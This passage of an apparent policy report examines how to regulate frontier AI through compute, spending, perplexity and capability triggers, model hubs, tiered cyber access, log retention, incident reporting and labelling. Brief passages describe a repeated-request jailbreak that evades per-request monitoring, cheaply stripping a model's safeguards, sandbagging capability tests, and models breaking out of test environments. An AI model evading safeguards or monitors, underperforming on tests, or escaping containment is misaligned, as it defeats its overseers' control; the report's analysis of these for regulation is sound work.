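| 6-fold (central estimate by Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 50-fold (highest estimate by Ho and colleagues) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The range is very wide because the estimate of *k* rests on only three model families with four models each. The newest, Llama 3.1, implies a 20-fold yearly fall, and the older two imply four- or fivefold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Using the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, they estimated a ninefold fall, with a range of 3 to 40.

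They also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, which is probably wrong. According to Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), many new methods help little or not at all in small runs but much more in large ones. If so, the compute needed for frontier abilities may be falling faster than an average over all sizes suggests.

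A regulator cannot write a sensible schedule for lowering the threshold every year when the rate it has to match lies somewhere between 1 and 50. Even at the central estimate, the threshold would fall to 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, and a run of that size costs about $4 million at $2 per chip-hour. A threshold that follows a fixed capability will therefore soon cover the small developers it was supposed to leave out. Holding it at 10^26 would exempt them for longer, but it would also exempt increasingly capable models.

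### Compute that the total leaves out

When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, took about 99 per cent of training compute. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put later stages such as reinforcement learning at 10 to 20 per cent, and many expected that share to grow. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason before they answer.

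Laws can count the later stages of training, as SB 53 does, but legislators still have to decide what else belongs in the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask about failed runs that a developer restarts, models that keep learning after release, and synthetic data (training text written by another model). The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, while SB 53 does not mention it. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 on synthetic data. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 by the European method, but leaving out the synthetic data reduces it to 0.95 × 10^26, which is under California's threshold.

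Developers have an incentive to choose whichever method keeps them below the threshold, and regulators would have to audit their training to detect this. Differences between state laws make the problem worse. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and a model could count as frontier in one state but not another.

Training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses at inference, when it produces answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, reasons before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has more time to reason. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, though its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on one task. Each could be below the threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to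 assume that such a group is safer than one large model.

**Distillation** means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented developer of Heron 2, uses that model to write 1 trillion tokens of examples. Inference takes about two operations per active parameter and token, so this costs:

2 × 250 billion × 1 trillion = 5 × 10^23 operations

Larkfield then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, including the examples:

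6 × 20 billion × 20 trillion = 2.4 × 10^24 operations

The total is 2.9 × 10^24, well below both thresholds, although the small model was distilled from one that took 1.5 × 10^26. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because the compute used to train the larger models would have distorted it. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 had a rule for models distilled from a frontier model, which applied if the compute cost more than $5 million. Larkfield's small model would fall below that limit, at about $4 million if a chip-hour costs $2.

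### The size of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI with finance, where products change quickly and regulators mostly supervise firms. Drugs, by contrast, change little once they are on sale, so regulators can approve each one.

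A trigger based on a company's spending avoids many of the problems that versions, fine-tunes and merges create for a register of models. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities, wherever they appeared, so nobody would have to decide what counts as a new model. The rules could also cover risks that do not come from any one model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or an employee who sabotages security systems. Accountants already audit companies' spending, but no comparable profession audits training compute.

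A developer could avoid a $1 billion spending test by splitting into several companies that each spend less. Courts and regulators have dealt with this trick before, for example through the common-control tests in banking law, and a split would be easy to notice in an industry with five to ten frontier developers in the US. Paying others to do the research would be harder to detect. A spending test is still better than SB 53's revenue test, which would miss a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell.

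The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they have no very good answer. Their trigger works well if the main risk comes from the newest and least understood systems, because a few rich companies will build those. If the main risk is a fixed ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, that ability will become cheaper to develop every year, and the trigger will miss most developers that have it.

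SB 27, another California bill of 7 December, combines the two approaches. It would define a "very large frontier developer" as one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model above 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they expect companies to get around this definition. The $1 billion counts only research on models above 10^25 operations, so a company could move work to smaller ones. The bill would also let each developer choose how to count its operations. Because the rule applies only to companies that meet both conditions, a company can escape it by avoiding either one. A rule that applied to companies meeting either condition would be harder to evade but would cover more firms.

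### Perplexity

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested another measure, perplexity, as a basis for limits that AI companies would agree on. Perplexity, a version of what researchers call loss, measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training, and a lower figure is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as saying that perplexity is a better guide than compute alone because much of the recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

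The comment is right about pre-training, since a better algorithm lowers the loss even if the compute stays the same. But Kaplan objects that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures behind this objection, with scores on a capability index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
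| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule for models with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed o3, which was more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Developers can also change the measured loss by altering the mix of training data or the format of the test, and each company measures loss with its own code, so a single legal threshold would not mean the same thing for every company. Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to improve a model. This objection applies more to limits than to reporting. Loss would be a useful extra field in a register, because it could reveal an unusually efficient training method that would not show up in the compute figure.

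### Measured capability

The most direct trigger is what a model can do. Executive Order 14409 takes this approach with its classified tests of hacking ability. This trigger would not go out of date as algorithms improved, and it would cover distilled models and models that use a lot of computing power to answer each question.

A trigger based on capabilities would come too late for an early warning, because nobody can test a model before it exists, and its abilities are hardest to judge during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that it would reward companies for not testing, because a developer that never tests for biological skills never has to report any. A developer that does test can get a low score by giving the model little time to think.

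Regulators can avoid most of this by using company size as the trigger for testing and requiring every company above the threshold to run the same tests, under conditions the regulator sets. A company then gains nothing by staying ignorant. The results can decide which models need stronger security or closer supervision. Anthropic's draft federal bill also has separate rules for who is covered and when the government can intervene. It would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

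### Users and clusters

The number of users measures how many people a failure could affect. The EU's Digital Services Act has special rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's reach when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk, and presumes a high impact on the market at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A flaw in a widely used model can do great harm even if the model has no exceptional abilities. But a count of users misses every model that a company keeps for itself, including models still in testing like those that broke into Hugging Face. Companies can also keep the number low by selling through resellers, since one business account may serve a million people.

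Cluster size, like training compute, gives early warning. Executive Order 14110 used it, and the US chip rule of November 2026 uses it at a much lower level, 12 million aggregate TPP. Inspectors can count chips without asking what the customer is training. A developer can evade the trigger by spreading work over several sites, and better algorithms weaken it as they do a compute threshold. Under the assumptions above, a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days needs about 32,000 H100s. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the same capability would need about 5,400 after one year and 900 after two, only slightly more than the roughly 760 that the November rule allows.

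### Matching triggers to chokepoints

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that a rule works better the more precisely it identifies a harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. For triggers, this mainly means using facts the actor already has. A cloud company cannot know a model's perplexity, and an app store has no record of how many chips a model was trained on.

| Trigger | Available before training | How a developer could stay below it | Where it fits best |
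|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Smaller or distilled models; favourable counting | Compute providers; early notices to a register |
| Cluster size | Yes | Several sites or providers | Compute providers |
| Company spending | Yes | Separate companies; outsourced research | Government register |
| Perplexity | Only as a forecast | Test format; more reinforcement learning | An extra field in a register |
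| Measured capability | No | Fewer or weaker tests | Register, for stricter duties; deployment services |
| Number of users or downloads | No | Resellers; copies on other sites | Deployment services; model hubs |

For a government register, company spending is the best test of who must report. Covered companies could then give notice of any planned run above 10^25 operations and test all their leading models, regardless of the models' size. Compute providers would keep using chips and hours, with a threshold low enough to allow for several years of better algorithms. A false alarm does little harm if the provider only has to keep a record or ask a question, but the threshold would be far too crude for deciding whom to punish.

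California can still change which companies SB 53 covers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of the choices the state faces as it puts the law into practice. The law also requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, starting by 1 January 2027.

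## Can the sites that distribute open-weight models be a point of control?

A reporting trigger works only if the government can reach the developer. An open-weight model may come from a foreign company that files nothing, or from a hobbyist who has modified someone else's model. Model hubs are among the few companies that both handle such models and keep records.

### From upload to takedown

Anyone with an account can create a page on Hugging Face and upload a model's weights. The uploader normally chooses a licence and adds a model card, which describes the model's purpose, training and known weaknesses. Hugging Face doesn't restrict uploaders to a fixed list of licences, and some licences contain unusual terms. Gorwa and Veale found that the licence for Baichuan 2, a Chinese language model, existed only in Chinese and required users to obey Chinese law. The OpenRAIL licences, which Hugging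 Face has promoted, withdraw permission from anyone who uses a model for certain purposes, such as predicting who will commit crimes.

By default, anyone can download a model's files. An uploader can gate a model so that users must first accept the licence and share their contact details, which go to the uploader, not to any authority. Users then fine-tune the model, merge it with others or quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Many upload the result as a new model. If someone complains about a model, the hub's staff can switch off its online demonstration, require visitors to log in, make the page harder to find or delete it.

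Hugging Face had more than 3 million public models at the end of November 2026. Users created about 2 million new pages for models, datasets and apps in the first ten months of the year, or about 6,500 a day, far too many for staff to review by hand. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new pages.

In the summer, about 44,000 models, or 1.5 per cent of the 2.96 million then on the site, accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. A rule limited to those models would cover nearly all downloads.

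Hugging Face's figures leave out ModelScope, the main Chinese hub, and the published totals don't show how large it is. Fortune (2026) compared more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But the trade-promotion body CCPIT describes the 3 billion as a total for all platforms, while the Google and Meta figures cover Hugging Face alone, so the comparison exaggerates Alibaba's lead. The figures also suggest that many downloads happen where a European or American regulator has no access to the records.

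### What a hub could be required to do

A hub could verify who is behind a model once its downloads pass a set number. This would add little for large companies, many of which already have verified accounts, but more for individuals and loosely organised groups, whose models account for about half of all downloads, according to Hugging Face. If an AI agent uploads the model, the duty would have to fall on the account holder.

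Hubs already let uploaders name the model theirs is derived from, which a register entry should also include, but counts based on this information are rough. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. A hub could check what uploaders report by comparing the two models' weights, because it holds both files and fine-tuned weights usually stay close to the originals. This would not work for distilled models, because their weights are not adapted from the original model's.

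Once a model leaves the hub, it is also easy to lose track of which models are built from it. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that the company behind the coding tool Cursor made its Composer model by fine-tuning a large Chinese one, but Cursor's customers see only the name Composer.

**Require evaluation results.** Developers of prominent models leave a good deal out of their documentation. About half the leading models on Hugging Face don't disclose the hardware used to train them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included full information about its training data. These checks cover only a few well-known models, and they don't show how complete model cards are across a whole hub or how many developers test for dangerous abilities.

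A hub could refuse to publish a large model until the uploader fills in its test results, but it couldn't tell from the form whether they were true. If the weights are open, a regulator doesn't have to rely on the developer, because any public laboratory can download the model and test it. Funding those tests is a better use of public money than checking forms on 3 million pages.

Hubs can clearly keep download records, since the dataset behind *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers weekly downloads of 851,000 models over five years. Interpreting the records is harder because automated systems download the same file repeatedly. This helps explain how one small text-search model reached 1.55 billion downloads in seven months with only 5,156 "likes", according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Records tied to named accounts would be more useful to an investigator, but they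 would show only who downloaded a copy from the hub, not who received it afterwards.

### What removals have achieved

Hubs can also remove models, and have done so for years with mixed results. In 2019 GitHub, a site for sharing software, took down copies of DeepNude, a program that generated fake nude images of women from ordinary photographs. Gorwa and Veale still found several copies there in autumn 2023.

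Other removals went too far. In 2021 GitHub deleted code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software, which hackers were already attacking. Security researchers objected that they needed such code for defence, and GitHub adopted a narrower policy aimed at active attacks that use its servers to deliver malware. Removing a model that is good at hacking would raise the same problem, because defenders could use it too.

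In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that appeared to generate audio of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Its staff cited the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited political activities. GitHub had received similar requests from the Chinese authorities in 2021 and apparently declined to remove the material worldwide. If a hub enforces every licence, a single programmer can use a licence clause to suppress satire that would be legal in most democracies.

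Many people used image-generating models from Civitai, a site that hosts them, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Civitai introduced rules against this in 2023, but moderators checked images made with a model of a real person only if the uploader had labelled the model that way. When Civitai began to remove models, users downloaded their favourites in case it removed those too. In 2024 it launched a private storage service that let users keep models after the site had deleted them.

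Payment companies had more effect than the critics. Civitai lost its card processor and had to stop taking card payments on 23 May 2025 (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). It then banned all models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness, citing both payment companies and new American and European laws (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). A rival, Tensor.Art, announced similar restrictions under the same pressure (404 Media, *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

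Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). The share that reappeared can't be calculated without the total number banned, and the count doesn't measure how many people use the copies. The ban probably reduced casual abuse, because Civitai showed sample images beside each model and directed visitors to a service that would run it for them, while users complained that Hugging Face lacked these previews. But the ban made little difference to people willing to download a model and run it on their own computers.

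Hubs could make it harder to re-upload removed models by comparing each new file's digital fingerprint with a shared list of those models' fingerprints. This would catch only exact copies, since changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Catching altered copies would require the same comparison of weights as checking a model's lineage.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The main objection to regulating hubs is that nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. Supporters reply that most users take whatever copy is easiest to find, so removing that copy still reduces use. The concentration of downloads mostly reflects small, old models, so it supports this argument less than it seems to. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion for 1 per cent. Thirteen of the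 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, according to The AI Wire, and none from 2026. The totals therefore provide little evidence of how people obtain the large, recent models that would most worry a regulator.

The easiest copy of a model to find is often one published by someone other than its developer. The AI Wire counted 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, and the Qwen team had published only 54 of them. If a hub deleted only the original page, thousands of usable versions would remain. To remove a model effectively, a hub needs good records of which versions derive from it.

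Removal also has to be quick. Interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, received nearly 19,000 likes in just under three months, more than 13,000 of them in the first month. If downloads follow a similar pattern, a review that takes two months will end after most interested people have downloaded the model.

Very large models are a partial exception, because few people can run them. The largest open model released in the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters. With each stored in 4 bits, or half a byte, the weights take up:

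2.78 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 18 of them. Most users would have to rent that hardware or pay a company that already runs the model. If the hub and the main hosting companies all dropped the model, most of these users would lose access. But well-funded criminal groups and foreign governments, the users a regulator has most reason to fear, would still have it.

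It would therefore make more sense to act before publication. A hub can tell a model's size from the upload and could hold the few very large ones for several days while a public laboratory tests them. However, the developer could publish on ModelScope, on its own website or through a peer-to-peer network, where users exchange files directly. Chinese companies release most of the largest open models, so a delay on Hugging Face alone might do little more than change where people find them first.

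Hubs are more useful as a source of early information. Lambert and Brand (2026) track about 1,500 of the main open language models. Using data that included Hugging Face downloads and counts of derivative models, they found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Congress did not begin to investigate the trend until April 2026.

### Chinese models in American companies

That investigation produced a joint report by the Republican chairmen of two House committees, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November. The chairmen compare Chinese open-weight models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone networks bought because it was cheap and later had to replace under a $5 billion government programme. They expect the models to be harder to remove, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products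 without disclosing where it came from.

Two of the companies the committees questioned show how little a government can see of the way downloaded models are used. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the US, where they help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so their use doesn't appear in trade or spending figures. A hub might have a record of the download, but the committees had to ask the companies how they used the models.

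The comparison with Huawei is weaker on removal, because replacing a model is much easier than rebuilding a phone network. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. The committees also accept that customers' data is much less likely to go directly to China, because the models run on American servers.

The committees' stronger warning is about hacking. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees say that users can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. They conclude that the United States can no longer be assumed to have a safe six-month lead, particularly in cybersecurity.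 But their own example implies a lead of about five months, which is only slightly shorter, and in October Epoch AI estimated the lead in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

General estimates of the gap between open and closed models are slightly shorter. Hugging Face's autumn report gives two to five months. Mozilla calculates a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete, and cites an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index. The gap depends heavily on the task. On one software engineering test, two Chinese open models solved 69 per cent of the problems, while the best model solved 74 per cent. On a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, scored 13 per cent.

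On these figures, restricting a dangerous closed model gives a government roughly four to seven months before a similar one is free to download. Officials could use the time to fix vulnerable software or warn banks, and hub data would help them notice when the open equivalent appears.

### What the EU exempts

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model, as long as the licence is free and open-source and they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid the Act's strictest rules by giving its weights away. Finished AI systems released under such licences have a separate exemption,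 which doesn't cover high-risk or prohibited uses or the duties to label chatbots and deepfakes.

Many "open" models may not qualify as open source under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which exclude licences that forbid commercial use or make large users obtain a separate licence. According to the House report, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

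Hubs have almost no duties under the Act. Gorwa and Veale explain that the Act treats them as neither developers nor users of AI, although national authorities can order removals under general product-safety powers. Legislators could classify hubs as distributors, but this would conflict with EU rules that limit platforms' liability for what their users upload.

### The case for leaving hubs alone

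Researchers depend on open models because they can examine the weights, repeat an experiment exactly and keep using a version after its developer stops supporting it. According to Hugging Face, three times as many papers at the latest editions of the three main AI conferences used only open-weight models as used only closed ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. A licensing system designed for companies as large as Alibaba could easily discourage the people who make such tools.

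Open models also put pressure on prices. In the software engineering test, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 succeeded on 69 per cent of tasks at a cost of $3.99 per task, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 70 per cent at $13.41 per task. Rules that made open models hard to publish would protect the largest closed developers from this competition. Lineage records for popular models would do much less damage than licences or compulsory delays, because they don't stop anyone from publishing or downloading.

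Defenders sometimes need an unrestricted model as well. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack code captured during the 2026 break-in, the safeguards of leading closed models blocked the work, according to The AI Wire. They finished it on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, the main subject of the House committees' warning about hacking.

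## What could be required where models are deployed?

A company that keeps its model's weights private has to run the model for every customer, so it can refuse a single request or close an account at any time. Cloud marketplaces, app stores and other companies between the developer and the user each have some of the same power.

### The services between a model and its users

Cloud companies, as well as developers, run programming interfaces to closed models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google operate marketplaces where a business can use several developers' models through its existing cloud account. These three companies take 29, 20 and 13 per cent of cloud revenue, according to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* in Issues in Science and Technology, so a rule on marketplaces would need to cover only a few firms. However, the cloud company may keep the records of what customers ask, in which case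 the developer sees less than it would through its own interface.

App stores know who made an app and what users complain about, but not what users ask it. They can still remove apps, as Apple did in August 2023 when it took many chatbot apps out of its Chinese store shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect. Payment companies know even less about how people use a product, but they can cut off its income, as they did with Civitai. Agent platforms run AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps, such as booking a trip or repairing software. These platforms can record what an agent does as well as what it writes.

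### Regulating uses instead of models

*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* (2026), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, proposes rules that depend on what people do with a model. It argues that weights and code are too easy to copy for a licence on models to work, whereas an AI product needs customers, money and links to real institutions before it can affect many people. Regulators would therefore enforce the rules through app stores, cloud platforms, payment systems, advertising networks and insurers. The duties increase with the risk of the use:

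| Use | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| General consumer use | Open-ended chat, creative writing | Tell users they are dealing with AI; publish a usage policy; let users report bad output |
| Low-risk assistance | Drafting, summaries | Simple disclosure; basic care with data |
| Decisions about individuals | Sorting job applicants, screening benefit claims | Written risk assessment; human oversight; a record of the model's origin and tests |
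| Safety-critical use | Clinical decisions, running infrastructure | Testing for that use before launch; monitoring; incident reports |
| Hazardous functions | Faking voiceprints to defeat security checks | Only verified operators in licensed facilities; a ban where the main purpose is illegal |

The investment firm a16z, which funds AI start-ups, also wants the law to regulate how AI is used. Its *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* compares a model to a hammer, because the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer but has no separate rules for how to make one. The comparison suits a model that people download and run themselves. It fits a hosted model less well, because the company that runs the model carries out each task and can see what the task is, which makes the company more like a contractor than a toolmaker.

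The great advantage of regulating deployment is that the rules apply close to the harm. For example, a rule on screening job applicants can define an unfair rejection. Unlike a compute threshold, such a rule does not become obsolete as algorithms improve.

But many products have no single use. A manager can paste job applications into an ordinary chatbot, and only the text of the request shows that a general consumer product is being used for hiring. Harms also overlap. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of companies that use AI to charge customers different prices for the same product, which can harm both the customers' privacy and their finances.

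The proposal also depends on facts about models more than its title suggests, because somebody has to test a model to find out whether it can perform a hazardous function. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject regulation by use for frontier AI and want the law to cover large developers instead, but regulating uses and regulating developers address different problems. Unfair hiring software needs a rule about hiring, regardless of who trained the model. A model that breaks out of a test environment has no deployed use to regulate, so only a rule on its developer would help.

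### Verified access to dangerous abilities

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each built something like the strictest tier for cybersecurity. Attackers and defenders in this field make many of the same requests, as Hugging Face's staff found when they analysed the break-in.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates its three levels of access with a published flaw in a common tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write a program to exploit the flaw but offered to help find vulnerable versions. With the access given to verified defenders, it wrote the program and a practice server to test it on. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gives to a smaller group for work such as authorised break-in tests, would run the attack against a live machine.

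OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less often than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more skilled. Similarly, Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, but Fable has extra safeguards and is more widely available. Ordinary customers can therefore buy a product that has the dangerous skills, and tiered access is only as effective as the safeguards that stop them from using those skills.

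Anthropic and OpenAI started with very different ideas of how many people to trust. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to large companies such as Apple and JPMorganChase and to just over 40 other organisations, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to make its tools more widely available for defence, with stronger identity checks for more powerful abilities. In October Anthropic also opened its programme to applications, including from individuals.

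Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work, and need a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. The middle tier is for organisations that are paid to attack systems or that test their own. They must run background checks on staff, use company-controlled devices and show evidence of their work, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. They can name up to 75 users. The top tier lets up to 25 users test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

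These checks are stricter than anything American law requires of a cloud company's ordinary customers. But the published list of documents covers an organisation's name, address and registration number and doesn't mention its owners, who would be identified under the customer checks proposed for compute providers. A front company with a year of paperwork and two certified employees might therefore pass.

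Criminals can also use an honest customer's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals stole an API key, the code that gives a customer's software access to its account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic now makes participants in its cyber programme replace such keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys from 15 December. A seven-day limit would have cut the criminals' access from about three weeks to a week at most, unless they could steal the replacement key too.

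Customers may want to build the extra abilities into their own products. Anthropic requires separate approval for this and does not yet accept products that let the final customer send requests directly to the model. That rule stops a verified company from passing its privileges to unverified customers, and a law on tiered access would need a similar rule.

Anthropic reports that none of the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved Fable or Mythos, apart from one case of illicit distillation. This is encouraging, but Fable was on sale for less than three months of that period, and the report covers only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

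A government could make tiered access compulsory for any model that scores above a set threshold on a standard test of hacking ability. It would also need to set the criteria for access and let people appeal decisions. At present Anthropic can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion", and an independent researcher whom both companies reject has nowhere else to complain.

### Keeping the logs

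Many businesses pay for zero data retention, an arrangement in which the AI company deletes each request and answer immediately after processing them. Software can still check each exchange for signs of misuse, but it cannot compare one exchange with another.

Some attacks are visible only in that comparison. In one technique, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each version has a 1 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 300 works is:

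1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Each request might look like an innocent mistake. Anyone who saw all 300 together would recognise the attack.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept requests and answers for its most capable models for 30 days, including when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Employees cannot normally read them. A small group of reviewers can open a conversation when an automated system flags it, and each time they do, it is recorded in a log they cannot alter. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rules apply on every platform that offers the models, so a customer cannot avoid them by switching cloud providers.

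Banks and other regulated businesses objected because their own rules restrict who may see clients' information. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes Anthropic as backing away after these objections. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise it had designed with more than 100 customers. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says a business can keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scans them. The software sends any warning to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to look at it. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

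This should work well against a stolen key or a dishonest employee, since the business wants to catch both. It does much less if the business itself is the wrongdoer, because the warning then goes to the wrongdoers. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 without data retention. Anthropic had argued that it could not detect the most sophisticated misuse without stored data, so it has accepted a gap in its monitoring to keep these customers.

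A regulator could close part of the gap by requiring the software to send the most serious warnings, such as repeated attempts to design a biological weapon, to an independent reviewer as well. It could also base how long records are kept on the model's abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic already do some of this. OpenAI may limit its more permissive cyber models where it cannot see the traffic, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.4-Cyber, a Locked-Down AI Model for Cyber Defense*. Anthropic restricts its cyber programme on Amazon's marketplace because people cannot yet review automated warnings there. Such a rule would not affect ordinary office use, which would reduce but not remove the objections to surveillance.

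Thirty days is short for an investigation. American agencies can ask a company to preserve a user's data for 90 days while they seek legal authority to read it, as Anthropic notes, but the request only helps if it comes before the company deletes the data.

### Reporting incidents

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds a flaw in the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. The duty falls on model developers, but the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, meaning finished products set up for some use. The definition covers events such as deaths, serious property damage and disruption of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether the definition also covers a model breaking into another company during a test and doing little damage.

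The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers partly fills the gap by treating a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident and calling for a first report within five days. California and New York also set deadlines for developers, but the developer is often not the first to learn of an incident. For example, OpenAI shut down a Cambodian gang that used ChatGPT for romance and investment scams after an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

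Incident-reporting rules would work better if they also covered the companies that build on a model. The rules could require a hospital software firm that sees a model give dangerous advice to tell the model's developer within days, and require the developer to tell the regulator if several such reports point to the same fault. One firm may see only a single odd answer, but the developer can search for the same fault across all its customers.

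### Labelling AI output

The EU and California both require companies to mark what their models produce. Under the AI Act, a company that offers a system for generating text, sound, images or video must mark the output in a form software can detect. People who publish deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial. These duties began in August 2026, with a few months' grace for systems already on the market.

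California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers AI-generated images, video and sound but not text. Companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users must put a hidden mark in this content, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool. If a licensee removes a system's ability to add the hidden mark, the company must cancel the licence within 96 hours of finding out. From January 2027, large online platforms must show users the information in such marks.

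Two common kinds of hidden mark are signed records and watermarks. A signed record is attached to the file and names the tool that made it. The record is hard to forge but easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't copy it. A watermark is a set of small changes throughout the image or text that software can recognise. Watermarks survive more editing, but rewriting a passage can remove one, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can often switch watermarking off.

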